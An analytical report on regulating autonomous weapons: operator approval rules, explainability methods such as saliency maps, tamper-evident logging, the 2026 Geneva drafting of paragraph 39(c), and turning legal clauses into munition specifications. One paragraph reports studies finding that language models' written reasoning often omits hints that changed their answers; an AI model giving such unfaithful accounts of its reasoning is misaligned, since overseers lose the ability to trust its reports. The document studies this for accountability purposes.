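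The denial that any such software existed is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch found. In it, the head of data science at the military's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". It is less certain what officers did with the recommendations. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, found that checks took from three minutes to five hours. It also reported that at the start of the war the military cut the required corroboration from two pieces of human intelligence to one. Some poorly trained soldiers reportedly attacked people without corroborating the software's prediction, and at times the only check was that the target was male.

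Kahn and colleagues cite that investigation when they say that the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The longer vetting times suggest that twenty seconds was not the general rule, but the same article supports the claim that some checks involved almost no scrutiny. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the military's systems.

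If commanders did lower the standard, an officer who checked only a target's sex was following orders, and automation bias is not the main explanation for the limited check. Training that officer to be more sceptical of computers would achieve little.

### Rules that measure more than approvals

An army can satisfy a rule that counts approvals by having someone press a button. The December draft recommended understandable interfaces, training, and preventing automation bias "as much as possible", but gave no measure for any of them. Negotiators could write more exact requirements, though each of the obvious measures has a weakness.

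A law could specify what a person must see before approving a strike. The list might include the image or signal behind the identification, its age, any contrary evidence, the civilians expected nearby, and whether software or a person proposed the target. The Washington Post found that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not distinguish targets proposed by software from those proposed by people. Inspectors could check the screens and logs. But an army could comply by displaying everything in a form nobody has time to read, and Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. An air defence crew might also be hit while waiting for a missing piece of information.

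A better version might require the operator to record an independent judgement before seeing the machine's, as participants in the experiments did. This would suit a missile battery much less well than a targeting office, where a few extra minutes seldom matter.

A limit on decisions per hour would address the pressure to produce targets. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour, and a three-minute minimum would reduce that to 20. Breaches would appear in the log. An army could get round the limit by bundling several targets into one decision, adding more officers, or leaving each file open for three minutes while the officer does something else. A fixed limit would also be deadly for defenders facing a salvo of missiles. Although Hawley is critical of Patriot, he thinks large attacks clearly require a high level of automation because operators who insist on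 close control may be overwhelmed.

A treaty can easily require training, but measuring it is difficult. Hawley says that before 2003, Army instructors rewarded "rote drills" and focused on certifying crews. Crews could pass and still be helpless when something unusual happened. He wants operators to practise on difficult cases over a long period and stay in the job long enough to become good at it. A treaty could require a minimum number of hours and an examination with unfamiliar scenarios, but armies would probably teach to the examination. A strict requirement could also leave batteries without qualified crews early in a war, when a country may need them most.

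Auditors could also check how often officers reject the system's recommendations. If a system is wrong one time in ten, as Lavender reportedly was, officers who check properly should reject about 100 of every 1,000 recommendations. An office that rejected only five would need to explain why. But a low rate may be appropriate for a more accurate system, and officers who know the expected rate can reach it by rejecting targets at random.

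Auditors would learn more by planting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the operators catch. Airports do this with luggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Tests of weapon operators should take place in a simulator, since a planted target in a live system could lead to a real strike. The auditors would have to plant correct warnings too, because a crew rewarded only for refusing might let a real missile through. Operators may be more careful when they suspect a test, but the tests can still reveal a lot. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 kept appearing in trials of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

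Negotiators would almost certainly exempt defence against incoming missiles from the slower of these requirements. That exemption needs careful wording. It would have covered both shootdowns in 2003, because the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as one kind of missile and the interference as another. A safer exemption would depend on facts that people can check beforehand, such as whether friendly aircraft are using the airspace and whether the battery has all their identification codes. The battery that shot down the Tornado would have failed both tests. But its main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, and some of those troops could have died if a rule had kept it from firing in time.

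## What could a legal duty of transparency require of a weapon?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 relied on a wrong symbol on their display. A duty of transparency might have required the display to show why the system had assigned that symbol. It might also have required the Army to find out beforehand that the system's classification criteria were too broad, or to keep records from which investigators could reconstruct the engagement. A weapon can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others, so a law has to specify what information must be available, to whom, and when.

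### Who needs to know what

Suppose that a munition searching five kilometres of road beside a town for armoured vehicles hits a civilian lorry. The commander who launched it needed to be able to predict what it would and would not attack there. A warning that it mistakes one flatbed lorry in fifty for an armoured vehicle would have helped far more than a description of its software.

The lawyers and engineers who reviewed the munition had months to examine it. They needed test results and details of the training images. They also needed some explanation of what the software responds to, because a classifier that has learned to detect mud instead of its intended target can pass every test on muddy roads.

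An investigator who arrives after the strike needs traceability to establish which software was running, what the camera recorded and who set the search area. Other governments and the public need some reason to believe the army's account, but the army is least willing to share information with them.

Diplomats in Geneva have differed over who needs a weapon to be explainable. On 2 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan linked predictability and reliability to the judgement people make before an attack, and traceability and explainability to the investigation afterwards. Britain wanted a weapon's outputs to be explainable to those who decide on its development and use, mainly reviewers and commanders.

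In another United Nations transcript, Britain also pointed out that "traceable" does not usually mean that a weapon can be traced to an accountable person. Engineers use the word to mean that a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed. An army could keep excellent records of these things and still not know which officer had approved the search area. A treaty that used the word without defining it might require only the engineering records.

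### Why a classification is hard to explain

A weapon that homes in on radars can compare each signal's frequency and pulse pattern with a stored list. If it attacks the wrong radar, an engineer can point to the entry that matched.

A neural network that recognises vehicles has no such list. It receives the camera image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each point. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, typically sets negative totals to zero, and passes the results to another layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. After many layers it produces a score for each category, such as "tank" or "lorry". A program, rather than a person, set the weights during training by adjusting millions of them a little at a time to reduce the errors on labelled pictures.

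The weapon's owner can see all of this, and an engineer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication. But no single step in the arithmetic corresponds to "it has tracks and a turret". One unit in the network may respond to several unrelated things, and recognising a turret may depend on many units. A court given the source code and the weights would therefore learn very little from them about why the munition hit the lorry, although an expert could run useful experiments on them.

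### Making a heat map

The most familiar attempt at an explanation is a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) introduced one widely used version in *Grad-CAM*. For the category "tank", it works as follows:

1. The network processes the image and produces a score for "tank", which we can call *y*.
2. The software takes the output of a late layer. This is a stack of coarse grids, and each grid *A* records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
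3. For each grid, it calculates how much *y* would rise if the values in that grid rose slightly. The average over the grid is that pattern's weight, *w*.
4. In each cell, it multiplies every pattern's strength by its weight, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero. The value of the cell is therefore max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …).
5. It stretches the finished grid over the photograph and colours the high values red.

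Suppose only two patterns matter. One responds to vehicle tracks and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to churned mud and has a weight of 0.6. In a cell over the vehicle, the track pattern has a strength of 3 and the mud pattern 0, which gives 1.5. In a cell beside the vehicle, the strengths are 0 and 4, which gives 2.4. The map is brightest over the mud, so a reviewer has good reason to suspect that the munition has the same problem as the classifier that mistook snow for wolves.

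A saliency map is much less informative when it looks right than when it looks wrong. If it highlights the vehicle, the network may be responding to the tracks, the outline or a shade of green paint that army ambulances share. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) illustrates this with a photograph of a dog, for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted almost the same parts of the animal. Similarly, a map for "tank" could highlight a civilian lorry, and an operator might take it as confirmation that the lorry is a tank.

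Resolution is another limit. In one common network, a 14 by 14 grid covers an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A vehicle seen from high altitude may fit inside a single cell.

### Whether explanations are faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drawing the maps again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before because they had been tracing edges in the photograph, yet a user would have found those maps convincing. Grad-CAM passed the test, so its maps depend on what the network learned, but people may still misread them.

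Explanations can help a reviewer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran the wolf and husky experiment in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, using a method that hides patches of an image to see which ones change the result. Of 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, 10 trusted the flawed classifier after seeing its predictions. Only 3 trusted it after they had also seen which patches mattered.

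But snow is easy to spot, and the experimenters had put it there. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations often failed to reveal a false cue that the user did not already suspect. Cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background, were particularly difficult to detect. A weapons reviewer has to find this kind of fault, since the supplier will presumably have removed the obvious ones.

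Requiring a weapon to explain its recommendations may not help its operators make better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was correct. They did no better than people who saw only how confident the system was. These tasks are very different from air defence, but there is no obvious reason why a frightened crew with a minute to decide would read an explanation more critically.

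Work on language models in 2025 did not remove the difficulty. Targeting software built on such a model could give its reasons in sentences, which are much easier to read than a heat map but may omit what influenced the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested written reasoning by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) instead traced some of the intermediate steps inside a model, and gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts tried. A munition's image classifier is far smaller, which should make it easier to study, but a method that works a quarter of the time is too unreliable to guarantee a court an explanation.

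This suggests that explanations should go to reviewers, who can test a suspicion by photographing the same tank on tarmac. A law that required the munition to display a justification for each target to its operator would be easy to satisfy with a picture that does little more than reassure people.

### What a log would have to record

Traceability is easier to specify because it requires records rather than understanding. An investigator of the lorry strike would want at least the following.

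| Record | Contents | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The exact images the software classified, with the weapon's position | What was visible, and how clearly |
| Software | The version of the model and the target profile | Whether the army used the version it had reviewed |
| Settings | Search area, duration, types of target, minimum score for an attack | Whether the strike fell within the commander's limits |
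| Outputs | The score of every object, including those the weapon passed over | Whether it had nearly attacked other lorries |
| Human inputs | Who set, approved, launched or tried to abort, and what their screens showed | Who decided what, and on what information |
| Times | Entries from synchronised clocks | Whether anyone could have intervened |
| Communications | Orders, warnings, lost links and jamming | Whether an order to abort reached the weapon |

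The record of what people saw on their screens is important. In the second Patriot shootdown, for example, a list of commands alone would not have shown whether the officer's display made clear that the batteries were in automatic mode.

With the images and the right version of the software, engineers can replay the decision. They can also change one thing at a time, for example by removing the mud from the images, and see whether the munition would still attack. These tests often explain the decision better than a heat map does, but they are possible only if somebody kept the data.

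Storage is manageable. An hour of compressed video at five megabits per second takes up about 2.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. But compression slightly alters the image, which may change how a network scores it. Uncompressed high-definition video would need roughly 670 gigabytes an hour. A sensible rule would require compressed video of the whole flight and uncompressed images for the ten seconds before each attack, which adds less than two gigabytes per attack.

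The bigger difficulty is that the munition explodes, which would destroy an ordinary recorder. It could transmit its data before impact, but jamming may block the signal, and transmitting can give away its position. A recorder tough enough to survive would add weight and cost, and the enemy would probably reach it first. The launch crew can, however, keep the records made at launch, including the software version, the settings and the human inputs. A treaty could require these launch records for every weapon, and flight data only from weapons that return or have a working link. Investigators of the lorry strike could then establish who authorised what, but they might never learn what the camera captured.

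An army that keeps its own log can alter it. One remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, changing one entry invalidates the hashes that follow. The army could still recompute all the hashes, so it would have to deposit the latest one at regular intervals with somebody outside the unit, such as a military prosecutor. The deposited hash would not reveal the log's contents. Hashing cannot correct an entry that was false when it was made, such as one recorded under the wrong name because an officer logged in with a colleague's password.

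### The drafting of paragraph 39(c)

Delegates in Geneva argued for at least two years over predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the four words were added to and removed from the text.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2024 rolling text | Effects must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| December 2025 rolling text | None of the four words; "understandable human-machine interfaces" recommended |
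| July 2026 draft report | All four, for the weapon's operation and functioning |
| Chair's August suggestions | All four, without "adequately", and effects must also be predictable |
| Revision of 3 September | Reliable, predictable and traceable |
| Adopted report, 4 September | None of the four |

Russia strongly opposed the 2024 wording, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS recommended testing and training so that people would understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but it included no duty to record anything. An understandable interface is also a poor substitute for the four missing words, because it can clearly display a wrong classification. Stop Killer Robots asked for the words to return, arguing that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects depends on them. In den Bosch restored them in June,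 and they became paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. The ICRC regarded the paragraph as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

In September, Russia objected that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates made a similar complaint but supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability. Turkey said that without the word "adequately", the text could seem to demand a guarantee that nobody can give for a learning system. Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier, and Pakistan readily agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable, so this part of the dispute looked easy to settle.

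Britain proposed keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable" because it thought the two were closely related. In den Bosch's revision the next morning kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable" instead. According to a third United Nations transcript, Chile, Peru, Austria and others regretted the loss of explainability, and most of them then concentrated on keeping the remaining words. The United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph. Israel agreed and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the terms set or how they related to IHL.

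That complaint had an answer, because a representative of Nottingham University read out definitions of all four terms the same afternoon and noted that engineers and regulators already use them in binding instruments. The definition of traceability, "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors", is close to a specification, although it leaves out the people involved. The definition of explainability was weaker because it referred to understanding a weapon's behaviour in foreseeable conditions without specifying who must understand it or how well. In den Bosch put the paragraph aside for further work, and the comparison in 한겨레21 found that all four words were gone by the following night.

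Only a weaker requirement remained, that the use and expected effects of these weapons "can be understood". According to the United Nations record, in den Bosch used those words when he presented the report a week later. This requirement doesn't entitle an investigator to any records, because an army could understand its munition perfectly well without recording what the weapon did.

In den Bosch had himself given the best argument for keeping traceability. On 2 September, Turkey said that international law had not settled which individual is responsible when a weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention, and asked for weaker wording on individual accountability. He replied that the text contained terms such as traceability because of this difficulty. Removing those terms makes the facts harder to find without settling who is responsible.

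### Reasons or results

The United States proposed a replacement for paragraph 39(c). It objected to any "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and said that IHL contains no such norm. Under its proposal, states would instead test a weapon's reliability, including how well it identifies and selects targets, so that they could use it in compliance with the rules on attacks. They would not need to know how a munition distinguishes tanks from lorries, as long as it did so reliably.

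Medicine gives this view some support. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on drugs such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, because careful trials showed that they were effective. He thought it a mistake to demand that medical software be explainable if that made it less accurate. In war, the same demand could lead to more deaths if the munition that nobody can explain hits fewer civilian lorries than one that follows simple rules.

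The comparison fails in one important respect. An enemy who learns how the munition recognises tanks will disguise them, move them among lorries or build decoys, whereas a disease cannot deliberately adapt to trial results. The reliability measured last month may therefore no longer hold. No test covers a disguise that nobody has thought of yet, but reviewers who know that the munition depends on the shape of the turret can at least guess what will make it fail.

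Switzerland asked how an army could comply with IHL if it could not predict a weapon's effects. The American proposal partly addresses this concern, because good test results can help an army predict those effects. Such predictions are most reliable in places that resemble the test range.

Rudin would avoid the dilemma by using interpretable models, which people can follow from the start, and she disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate. Her approach is quite realistic for a weapon that matches radar signals, but harder for one that has to find a half-hidden vehicle in a camera image, where neural networks have a large advantage. Negotiators could still treat the two kinds of model differently, for example by allowing unexplained classifiers at sea and requiring interpretable ones near towns.

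A more modest duty would apply after something goes wrong. An army whose munition hit a lorry would have to replay the log to find the cause, and stop using that version near civilians until it had. Aviation authorities do much the same when they ground an aircraft type after unexplained crashes. The army would need the log, but nobody would have to be able to explain every decision in advance. An army at war would also want an exception to the duty, probably a wide one.

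### Military and commercial secrets

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If the enemy learned that the munition looks for turrets, a few sheets of plywood might defeat it. A log recovered from an unexploded munition could reveal the search area, the target profile and the minimum score for an attack. Encryption reduces that risk, though a captured weapon may also contain the key.

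The Geneva texts protect secrecy much more firmly than they promote openness. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices on weapons reviews, but only voluntarily and "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". The United Arab Emirates called these limits very important. Pakistan considered the limits well balanced and also defended all four terms in paragraph 39(c). Pakistan's two positions were consistent, because a state can trace and explain its own weapon's behaviour without showing the results to anyone else. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for deleting a duty to keep records.

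The law could limit who may read a weapon's records. A national reviewer could see everything, including the training data. A military prosecutor could see the full log of one strike. A foreign government might receive only a summary and the hash of the log, which would let it check later that nobody had changed the file. Families of the dead would probably get even less, and would have to trust a prosecutor who works for the same state as the commander.

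Commercial secrecy can make it hard for even a government to examine its own weapons. If a manufacturer treats its training images and model as trade secrets, the army that buys the munition may be unable to find out whether most of the tanks in the images stood on mud. The army also could not replay the strike on the lorry without help from the manufacturer, which might be at fault.

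## How do lawyers, engineers and ethicists turn a clause into a specification?

The December 2025 draft recommended limits on an autonomous weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Years before anyone launches the weapon, its manufacturer needs to know exactly which targets are allowed, how many minutes it may operate and how often it may fail. These details may matter more than the wording of the clause to a person living near a target.

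### From a principle to a test result

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes how designers turn a value into a norm and then into a checkable requirement. In one of his examples, concern for animal welfare leads to the norm that hens need enough space, which European law turned into a requirement of at least 750 square centimetres of cage per hen. An inspector can measure the cage, but nobody can deduce that figure from the idea of welfare, and hens can still suffer in a cage that complies.

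A weapon goes through similar steps, and different people take the decisions at each one.

| Step | Example | Who mostly decides | What may be missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | People should control the effects of force | Ethicists, politicians and the public | Any named duty |
| Clause | States should limit how long a weapon operates | Diplomats and their lawyers | The reason for the limit |
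| Requirement | The weapon disarms itself when its time runs out | Procurement officials and systems engineers | Other readings of the clause |
| Criterion | At most 60 minutes | Engineers, with or without legal advice | Harm that the number does not measure |
| Evidence | Records of timed flights | Testers and weapons reviewers | Conditions that nobody tested |

The main reason to limit the duration is that information about civilians goes out of date. An engineer who has only the clause may start the clock at launch, even if the last surveillance flight was three hours earlier. The weapon would then pass every test of its timer and still attack using information that is four hours old.

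A ministry that wants the manufacturer to build in the four limits also has to change the "should" in the Geneva text to "shall" in the contract, which it can do without any other government's consent.

Boutin recommends "compliance by design", which means treating legal norms as system requirements from the start. The idea comes from value-sensitive design, a method of building ethical values into a technology during its design. Boutin argues that early design choices largely determine whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, whereas the operator who fires it may have little control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) puts similar weight on procurement. In an event notice published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, SIPRI describes procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people and the machine will interact.

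### Why the professions misunderstand one another

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Letendre, a dean at the US Air Force Academy, tries to teach military lawyers enough robotics to question an engineer. Letendre had already explained the law to engineers in a companion article, published in the proceedings of an engineering conference because few engineers read law reviews.

Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" has more than one meaning. Diplomats use it for what a weapon does without a person, but Letendre describes several American scales that measure different things. One classifies a system by whether the person or the machine makes the decisions. Another rates what the machine could do by itself, regardless of its mission. A munition whose autonomous mode the army has locked could rank lowest on the first scale and highest on the second.

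The word "control" causes more trouble, because to an engineer it means the decision-making inside a system. A controller compares what the machine is doing with what it should be doing and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. A complex robot runs thousands of such control loops at once. An engineer can therefore truthfully report that a munition stayed under control for its whole flight even though nobody was watching it.

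"Reliability" causes similar confusion. Engineers usually mean the probability that a system will perform its specified function for a given time under given conditions. By that definition, a munition specified to attack every signal of a certain type works reliably when it attacks a friendly radar emitting that type of signal, though a lawyer would probably call it unreliable.

A shared glossary would help with these words but not with "reasonable" and "feasible". Like other legal standards, these two depend on the facts of a particular case, and what they require is usually decided afterwards. An engineer has to choose the minimum score at which the software will treat a signal as a target before those facts exist. If the engineer asks how certain the software must be, a lawyer can correctly answer that it depends on the circumstances, but the engineer cannot program that answer.

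Lawyers also have a professional reason to avoid giving a number. A memorandum accepting one attack on a civilian radar in every 1,000 flights would look terrible in court after the first such attack. Without that memorandum, the software still has a minimum score, but it may be one whose implications no one with legal training has considered.

Letendre ties reasonableness to how a machine represents its surroundings. The machine's controller acts on a model built from sensor data, not directly on the world. A robot whose only sensor is a thermal camera has a map of temperatures, with no distances or speeds. A munition that senses only radar signals has no buses in its model, so it makes little sense to ask whether it held a reasonable belief about the buses, and the question has to be about the people who sent it there.

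Rules can also conflict. Letendre imagines a weapon that must not fire at a child but may fire at anyone shooting at friendly soldiers. It then encounters a gunman holding a child hostage. Programmers can rank the two rules or give each a weighted vote, but either choice settles a question about protecting civilians, possibly without the programmers noticing. Letendre therefore wants lawyers to ask how a system resolves such conflicts, what its sensors can detect, and how people check that it has learned the right lessons. Commanders are supposed to bring the lawyers and programmers together, since a commander remains legally responsible for using the weapon properly.

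### A specification for a radar-hunting munition

Suppose an army wants a new munition that searches for air-defence radars, like the one in the convoy example, and decides to follow the December draft from the GGE on LAWS. All the numbers below are invented.

The army's lawyers begin with the types of target, approving three models of air-defence radar that are military by nature and rejecting a fourth because civilian airports also use it. The munition attacks the source of a signal if the signal's match with an approved model scores above a minimum. Lowering the minimum leads to more attacks on civilian transmitters, while raising it leaves more air-defence radars working, which may help shoot down the army's aircraft. Engineers can plot the two kinds of error against each other, but the plot does not show which balance is acceptable.

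Suppose the army decides that at most one flight in 1,000 may end in an attack on a civilian transmitter. A survey finds 200 such transmitters in a typical search area, mostly telephone masts, radio links and boats' radars. Dividing the permitted risk equally among them allows each a 0.001 ÷ 200, or five in a million, chance of being attacked per flight.

The unit matters because the munition may examine each transmitter 60 times in an hour. If the contract allows a risk of five in a million per examination instead of per flight, the total risk could be as high as 200 × 60 × 0.000005, or 6 flights in 100. That could be 60 times the risk the lawyers had approved, even though their documents and the engineers' would both contain the figure "five in a million".

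To set the duration, somebody has to estimate how quickly the surveillance becomes outdated. Suppose civilian vehicles stop beside a likely radar position about once every 20 hours, at random. The chance that at least one has stopped there within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which is 4.9 per cent after one hour and 9.5 per cent after two. If the army accepts a 5 per cent chance, it can allow about an hour from the last surveillance. But refugees do not travel at random, and a single evacuation order could put hundreds of vehicles on the road together.

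A percentage can't replace the proportionality assessment either, because the assessment depends on the military value of destroying the radar. The hour works best as a maximum in the software. A commander would often have to set a shorter time, and the maximum would occasionally prevent a lawful attack.

If the enemy jams satellite signals, the munition has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error may grow by about a kilometre an hour. To stay inside a square of ten by ten kilometres, it should therefore attack only within the inner eight by eight. That reduces the usable area from 100 square kilometres to 64, so commanders will be tempted to draw a bigger square.

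A munition with one warhead can strike only once, but an army can launch twelve together. The draft defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons", so lawyers have to decide whether the limit on the number of engagements applies to each munition or to the whole group. Here they require a launcher that allows no more than four munitions in one area without a new order.

| Requirement | Illustrative value | Where the value comes from | Evidence |
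|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | 3 models of radar | **Legal judgement** | Signed legal review |
| Flights ending in an attack on a civilian transmitter | At most 1 in 1,000 | **Legal and ethical judgement** | Signed decision with reasons |
| Risk to each civilian transmitter per flight | At most 5 in a million | Calculation from the row above and a survey | Trials with recorded civilian signals |
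| Chance that civilians have stopped beside a radar | At most 5 per cent | **Legal and ethical judgement** | Signed decision with reasons |
| Time since the last surveillance | At most 60 minutes | Calculation from the row above and traffic data | Timer tests and launch records |
| Search area | At most 10 by 10 km | **Legal judgement**, repeated for each mission | Mission settings |
| Flights ending in a strike outside the area | At most 1 in 10,000 | **Legal and ethical judgement** | Signed decision with reasons |
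| Margin inside the boundary | 1 km | Calculation from the row above and measured drift | Flights under jamming |
| Strikes per munition | 1 | Design of the warhead | Inspection |
| Munitions in one area without a new order | 4 | **Legal judgement** | Launcher records |

Six of the ten values depend on a legal or ethical judgement, and most of the others are calculated from those six.

Comparing the values also reveals a choice that is not visible in the clause. This army tolerates a risk of up to 5 per cent that civilians are beside the radar, but only 0.1 per cent that the munition attacks a telephone mast or other civilian transmitter. The difference has a legal basis, since the law forbids attacking civilian objects but allows incidental harm that is not excessive. An ethicist would still want to know why the army is fifty times stricter about the mast than about the people. The army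 would have to answer, and it might have a good reason, for example that most vehicles beside a radar turn out to be military.

The table also omits the clause's main aim, that the people responsible can anticipate the effects. A munition could meet all ten requirements even if the commander using it did not know about the 5 per cent.

### What people have built and tried

Several groups have worked on parts of this translation. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts measures into limits on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and arrangements for human supervision. For the radar munition, the three might be the approved list, a warning that keeps civilians off a road, and a data link. The study is a useful checklist because one measure can make up for the weakness of another, but it leaves states to set the numbers.

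Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, regards meaningful human control as useless and potentially harmful until it is refined, and proposes assessing weapons by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography correspond closely to two of the draft's limits. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* explains how the parts of control depend on one another, which a list of limits does not. Users need to understand the weapon and its surroundings to choose suitable settings, and they need both that understanding and control of the context to predict the result. In the specification above, the 60-minute limit is worthless if the commander isn't told when the last surveillance flight took place.

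Computer scientists have tried writing legal and ethical requirements in formal languages that software can check. One language expresses rules in the form "when this happens, do that within so many seconds, unless an exception applies". In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024), teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers tested a tool for this language in nine case studies. It checks whether rules contradict or duplicate one another, are too restrictive, or leave a concern unaddressed. The teams found 62 problems in 233 requirements.

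These systems included care robots and drones that look for diseased trees. None was a weapon, but the method would suit the munition. One rule might require it to attack within 30 seconds of identifying a listed radar, and another to disarm within 20 seconds of losing satellite navigation. A checker would detect that both rules can apply at once, but people would still have to decide which should prevail.

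Work on weapons has been more experimental. In 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues described an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. The result shows that a program can apply a prohibition once it has the relevant facts. Recognising a cemetery or a funeral from the air is a separate and probably harder problem.

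*Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) sets out the legal tests and variables that targeting software would need, and a structure for a hypothetical system that applied them. Any such system needs values for military advantage and civilian harm that it can compare, but the law does not supply a scale for either.

Engineers have also written general standards through the IEEE, their largest professional association. IEEE 7000, from 2021, prescribes a process in which designers ask the people affected what they value, rank the answers and trace each system requirement back to a value. IEEE 7001 defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. Neither standard determines how much an army should value a civilian's safety, or which level of transparency a munition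 needs. Reaching Critical Will lists a 2025 working paper in which Brazil considered a third IEEE standard for autonomous weapons. The standard is an ontology, a set of precisely defined terms and relations for ethically driven robots, and could reduce confusion over words like "control".

The most practical joint work is probably *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It grew out of consultations with military, technical and legal experts, and UNIDIR presented it to GGE delegates in March 2026 as a "field manual". The compendium describes fictional battles on land, at sea and in the air. Users can take an existing weapon and ask whether anyone could use it lawfully in a given battle, or they can start from the intended effect and the law and work backwards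 to requirements such as sensor accuracy or how precisely the weapon must keep within a boundary. After a first analysis, they change the conditions and reassess their conclusions.

In one of the scenarios, the radar munition's target is a mobile air-defence missile system hiding in a crowded city. The system moves between residential blocks, imitates civilian communication signals and switches its radar on only briefly. If the city contained 10,000 civilian transmitters instead of 200, with the same risk of five in a million for each, the munition could attack one of them in as many as one flight in 20, even before allowing for the imitation. The search-time calculation no longer holds either, because civilians are beside the target from the start. A munition that met its specification in the countryside would therefore be unacceptable in this city.

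Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately give no legal conclusions, so users cannot check their specification against a model answer. Two governments working through the same battle are quite likely to produce different requirements, because many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from much older disagreements about the law, as UNIDIR found in earlier consultations. UNIDIR also found strong interest in practical compliance measures, even among states that interpret the law differently. It held four morning workshops on the scenarios during the GGE's final session, according to UNODA.

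### Who should choose the numbers?

A serious objection is that translating a clause into a specification transfers legal choices to people whom nobody appointed to make them. A programmer who sets a minimum score is deciding how much risk civilians must bear, and a committee that writes a standard may decide it for a whole industry. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that this is already happening with AI in general, as providers rather than regulators increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. Arms manufacturers would likewise have an interest in criteria that their products already meet.

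Standards bodies can also settle questions that would remain blocked for years in the CCW. The IEEE, for example, normally approves a standard if at least 75 per cent of the votes are in favour. Its working groups consist largely of volunteers, many of whom work for companies. This process is useful for setting the format of a log file, but it would be hard to defend for setting the number of civilian transmitters an army may hit.

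The objection is weaker against translation itself, because somebody has to choose the numbers anyway. The people who set the Patriot's overly broad classification criteria, for example, in effect decided which aircraft the system might classify as missiles. A written specification would at least let a lawyer see such a choice and dispute it before an accident.

States can also set the most important numerical limits themselves, as they did for landmines. The technical annex to the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 limits how often anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to disable themselves. At most 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with a backup mechanism no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Diplomats agreed on these limits and left engineers to work out how to meet them. An annex on autonomous weapons could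 likewise limit the risk of attacking something that is not on the approved list.

Some values in the specification would have to stay secret. If the enemy learned that the munition could search for only 60 minutes, its crews could switch off their radars for an hour. A treaty could publish the acceptable risks and let each army keep its operating limits confidential, though other states would then find it harder to check those limits.

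Within a government, the remedy is to make a named person sign for each judgement. The American military already does roughly this for safety risks. Under the standard MIL-STD-882E and related acquisition rules, a programme manager may accept a medium risk of an accident, but only the service's acquisition executive may accept a high one. An army could require a lawyer's advice and a senior official's signature for each of the six judgements in the table. Engineers would still advise on what was achievable, and their advice would carry a lot of weight, because an official who rejected "one in 1,000" would have to pay for something better or do without the weapon.

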